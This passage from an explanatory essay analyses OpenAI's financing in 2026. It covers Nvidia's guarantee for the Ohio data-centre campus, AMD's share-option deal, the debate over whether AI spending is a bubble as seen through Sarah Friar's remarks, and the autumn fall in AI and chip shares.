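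By then some critics were using "bailout" for much more than rescues. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply it to a bill that they say is full of favours to the AI industry. Sacks, however, had offered easier permits as an alternative to a bailout. The disagreement is partly about whether public support includes measures such as faster permits, which do not leave taxpayers owing a bank $4.5 billion.

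### Federal land and Nvidia's guarantee

No federal guarantee for OpenAI's data centres had become public by early December 2026, and Horowitz was still writing about a bailout as a future event. It is less clear whether Congress has acted on the tax credit. But the government has helped OpenAI in other ways, most visibly at the campus SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. The site includes federal land where the government used to enrich uranium, and NVIDIA (2026) names the Energy and Commerce departments as collaborators. US officials say Japan is paying for 9.2 GW of gas-fired power there under its 2025 trade deal with the US, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

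The guarantee came from Nvidia, in a deal that shrank from a proposed $250 billion to $105 billion. The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks on 26 July, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026). Reuters confirmed the outcome on 17 August in Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

Under the signed terms, OpenAI pays rent for 20 years. If it defaults, SB Energy has to find another tenant or sell the site, and Nvidia makes up the difference if the proceeds fall short of an agreed minimum value. So if the minimum for one building were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. (Those figures are invented too.)

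OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. That promise may not be worth much, since OpenAI would have just failed to pay its rent when Nvidia tried to collect.

Accounts differ on whether the guarantee also covers rent. Rooprai and Bautzer report Nvidia's statement that it includes part of the lease and power payments, while The Next Web says it covers only the buildings' value. In a filing with the US stock market regulator, quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026), Nvidia calls the agreements "residual value guaranties", which fits The Next Web's description better. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a data centre's value to its owner depends mainly on the rent it can earn.

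Nvidia could afford to pay. It earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), so the full $105 billion would take about five months of profit at that rate. The danger is that OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, and Nvidia would then be selling fewer chips while SB Energy struggled to find a new tenant. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, which limits the risk a little.

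Instead of charging a fee, Nvidia requires the site to use only its chips. That conflicts with Friar's plan to write contracts that let OpenAI change suppliers and hardware, and it excludes OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, from what may become OpenAI's largest campus. A government guarantee would probably not have required this.

Nvidia's guarantee also excludes the chips, which Friar had been talking about. It supports the land, power and buildings, which are easier to borrow against because they can outlast several generations of hardware. Huang expects the first 4.25 GW to bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and its partners still have to find the money for that equipment.

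## Whether AI spending is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble can mean different things. Some think AI shares cost more than future profits can justify, which is roughly how The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) defines the word. Others think companies are building more data centres than customers will fill, or that AI will never earn back what it costs. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Share prices could halve while every data centre stayed full, and AI could be very useful to customers while those who paid for the hardware lost money.

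Friar firmly denies that OpenAI is building too much or that AI lacks value. She is less definite about share prices. Her colleagues have used the word "bubble" more readily than she has.

### What Friar has said since 2025

After Altman spoke of an AI bubble in August 2025, Friar told CNBC that he probably meant some investments would turn out badly (Jain (2025), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Clarifies Sam Altman’s ‘AI Bubble’ Remarks*). A month later, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, agreed with Altman and said more bluntly that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" (Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman’s belief*).

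On 5 November, in the interview where she suggested a federal backstop, Friar said, "I don't think there's enough exuberance about AI." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) reports that she was referring to its practical uses. The remark is consistent with her suggestion of a backstop, because lenders who are too pessimistic about AI charge too much for loans, and a guarantee would correct that. But it would pass lenders' losses to taxpayers if their pessimism is justified.

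In OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), released in January, Friar said that a bubble suggests "investing ahead of demand", whereas OpenAI was "if anything behind demand". A week later she wrote about a gap between what AI can already do and the value that organisations get from it. *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) reports her adding that OpenAI's heaviest users use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user. Friar sees room for growth in that gap, but a sceptic could equally say that most customers have not yet found much worth paying for.

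By the end of April Friar saw "a vertical wall of demand", though she would not say that OpenAI had hit all its targets (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026)). In June she told the All-In podcast that OpenAI still would not have enough compute in 2026.

She has been less definite about share prices. CEOInterviews.AI's page *Sarah Friar* quotes an interview in which she said it was "really hard to say there's bubble being created right now", but accepted that markets go up and down. In September she said OpenAI's fastest-growing listed customers had beaten analysts' profit forecasts and that their shares could rise much further. That is the closest she has come to denying that shares are overpriced, but it concerns companies that use AI more than those that build it.

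### Used chips and expensive engineers

Friar made the September remarks in *What is Experience Worth in the Age of AI?*, an episode of Grey Matter, a podcast by the advisory firm Consello. What follows paraphrases 赵's Chinese translation, *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. Friar compared the spending to building railways, because OpenAI has to pay now for capacity it will use years later. Her team was already working on 2030 to 2035.

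She also said that computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what she paid. That would be remarkable, since chips normally lose value quickly, but it is unclear whether she meant hardware or computing capacity. In the translation she speaks of a computer, which may be a slip for "compute", while 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI CFO：一年前买的算力涨了3—5倍，可惜还是买少了* refers to computing power in its headline and second-hand hardware in its text. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, and a contract at last year's rent becomes more valuable when rents rise, but OpenAI may not be free to sell it. The best test of her claim would be to compare the cost of buying or renting the same chip in each year.

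Some evidence supports her general point. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, said the price of the fast memory in most AI chips had risen four to five times, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026). He also said OpenAI had bought chips from Elon Musk that were one and a half to two generations old. Old hardware therefore still has buyers. But memory is only part of the cost of a chip, and Feldman has an interest in the memory shortage because Cerebras sells OpenAI chips that do not need that memory. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee also excludes chips, although guaranteeing their price would carry little risk if they reliably gained value.

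Friar's other example was an engineer who costs $250,000 a year. If a $12,000 tool gives a company the output of three engineers, she said, the company should be happy to pay for it. A much smaller gain would also justify the price. The tool costs about 5% as much as the engineer, so it roughly breaks even if it raises the engineer's output by 5%.

Even when $12,000 is a bargain for the customer, OpenAI may not make a profit. That depends on whether it can serve the customer for less than that and whether a rival charges a lower price. At $12,000 each, OpenAI would need more than 23 million such customers to reach the $280 billion of revenue it has projected for 2030.

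### Money that returns to the supplier

OpenAI's deal with AMD shows how circular financing can work, and why critics worry that it inflates the demand for chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* describes most of the steps:

1. OpenAI agrees to buy AMD chips worth about $90 billion. AMD's market value rose by $63 billion on the news.
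2. As OpenAI deploys the chips, its option on up to 160 million almost free AMD shares takes effect.
3. OpenAI can sell those shares at the market price and use the money to buy more AMD chips.
4. AMD reports the chip sales as revenue, which supports its share price and makes OpenAI's remaining options more valuable.

Every $100 of AMD's share price is worth up to $16 billion to OpenAI. At about $560 a share, the full option would pay for all the chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because they then own a smaller part of the company.

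In effect, AMD has given a large customer a discount, which is normal business, and OpenAI gets working chips. But this discount is unusual because it shrinks when AMD's shares fall. OpenAI might then have to cut its orders, which would reduce AMD's revenue and push the shares down further.

The circular financing between Nvidia and OpenAI turned out smaller than Warren feared in January 2026. Nvidia's $30 billion investment would cover only 12% of the roughly $250 billion cost of building the 5 GW of capacity announced with it.

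The partners' debts are the more serious problem. Warren wrote that CoreWeave had taken on much of its debt specifically to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, and the credit rating agency Moody's has raised concerns about how far Oracle relies on OpenAI. If OpenAI paid late, a partner like CoreWeave might default, and its lenders could seize its chips and sell them. Many such sales would lower the price of used chips and reduce the value of the collateral behind other loans. A fall in the high resale prices that Friar describes would therefore hurt many lenders at once.

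### The railway precedent

Friar had already compared AI with the railways in October 2025, in T. Rowe Price's *The Long View* (2025). Her interviewer asked how long investors should expect to wait for a return on the track OpenAI was laying. She replied that a railway had to reach the next city before it could carry a train, whereas AI was earning money before its track was finished. She said OpenAI would probably already be producing "quite a bit of cash" if it stopped investing in research.

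That is a good answer to the worry about delay, but it does not address overbuilding. In Britain in the 1840s, investors paid for more railway lines than the traffic could support, many of which competed with each other. The lines remained useful, but railway shares lost more than half their value, and most people who bought at the peak lost money. Several AI companies are now similarly building for many of the same customers.

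Fortune (2025) described a group of technology executives who call AI a good bubble because they expect strong companies to emerge after the weak ones fail. They may be right about the economy as a whole, but people who lent money to the weak companies could still lose it.

AI may also leave less behind than the railways did, a question raised by the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. Railway track lasts for decades, and a data centre's building and power supply can too, but its chips, a large part of the cost, are out of date within a few years.

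### Today's shortage and the capacity for 2030

Feldman argues that AI can't be a bubble because builders in past bubbles got ahead of demand, while AI companies all have orders they cannot fill. Those unfilled orders are strong evidence against overcapacity in 2026 but much weaker evidence against it in 2030, and Friar said in January that she already had to order computing power for that year. Today's shortage mostly shows that the industry ordered too little a few years ago.

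A shortage can lead to a glut, because buyers who fear missing out order extra capacity early, and it may then arrive all at once. Feldman sees some benefit in slow building permits for this reason, and compares them to the signals that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time.

Better technology also raises the usage OpenAI needs to keep its machines busy. It plans to have 30 GW of computing capacity, about 16 times what it had at the end of 2025. If better chips and software double the work each gigawatt can do by the time it gets there, usage will have to grow more than thirtyfold. That could happen because, as Friar argues, lower prices bring in new uses. But what customers pay matters as well as how much they use, and in 2026 they are covering less than half of OpenAI's spending, so today's demand is based on subsidised prices.

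The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects AI capital spending to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If everything bought with that money lasted five years, recovering the cost would take $2 trillion a year in revenue from customers. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because cloud companies also sell AI and buildings last longer than chips, but revenue would still have to grow enormously.

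### Adoption and profit in 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Use is still rising gradually. But in the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before.

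Friar prefers to point to the companies that gain most from AI. In January she cited a McKinsey study in which companies in the top quartile had productivity gains of 27% to 33%, and in September she said that developers at the network equipment maker Cisco had become three to ten times as productive. Both kinds of evidence can be right. The 37% may be gaining more each year, which a question about "any effect" would miss, and companies may be passing some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices because of competition. Still, OpenAI can meet its forecasts only if ordinary companies pay much more for AI, and most of them do not yet see an effect on their profits.

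### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip companies did worse, with their main US index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

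Investors evidently decided they had been paying too much for chip shares. Whether that makes AI spending a bubble depends on the definition. At the Milken Institute's panel *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* in May 2026, the moderator noted that the historian Charles Kindleberger counted only bubbles that had popped, which makes it impossible to identify one in advance.

The November fall in tech stocks does not show that demand for AI is weak. In October, the report of a lower run rate at OpenAI pushed AI shares down even though the company had not lost sales. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the November fall partly to fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. Slower building would make compute scarcer. Anthropic's new shares were well above their offer price in early December. OpenAI's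 sales growth did stall that autumn, as Constantin noted, but that is better evidence about OpenAI than about the whole industry.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who joined Friar on the January podcast, goes further and calls share prices "mostly irrelevant". He would instead count API calls, the requests that software sends to AI models, and points out that internet traffic showed no bubble when dot-com shares crashed. But many telecoms companies that had laid cable for that traffic went bankrupt. OpenAI can't ignore share prices, because it depends on investors' money and on options like AMD's.

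In early December Friar said investors ask her most about trust and how OpenAI will make money, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). On trust, she said OpenAI would hold back a model that was not ready, although that would delay the revenue meant to pay for its computing power. On making money, she pointed to advertising revenue, which had risen from an annualised $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this pace may not last beyond the holidays.
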